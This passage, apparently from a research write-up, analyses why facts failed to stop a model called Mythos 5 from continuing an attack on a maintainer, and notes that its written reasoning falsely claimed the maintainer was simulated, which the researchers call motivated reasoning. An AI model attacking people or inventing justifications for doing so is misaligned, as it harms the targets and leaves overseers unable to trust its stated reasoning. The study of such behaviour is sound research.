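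Behaviour alone cannot show why the facts failed to stop the attack. They may have had no effect on the computation that chose the next action, or they may have reduced the model's preference for attacking without reversing it. As in the conflict tests, the preferred option's lead can shrink a great deal without changing the choice. The replay also cannot show whether an earlier instruction's effect had weakened, because the researchers did not measure the model's internal state or vary the length of the history independently.

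The model's written reasoning does not settle the question. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and did so more often as the task went on, although the evidence did not support it. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though a human programmer could just as easily have one. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" because the invalid arguments they found always favoured continuing. But they acknowledge that they cannot verify whether the written reasoning reflects what caused the behaviour. The model may have attacked because it believed the target was simulated, or it may have written a justification for an action that other parts of its computation had already determined.
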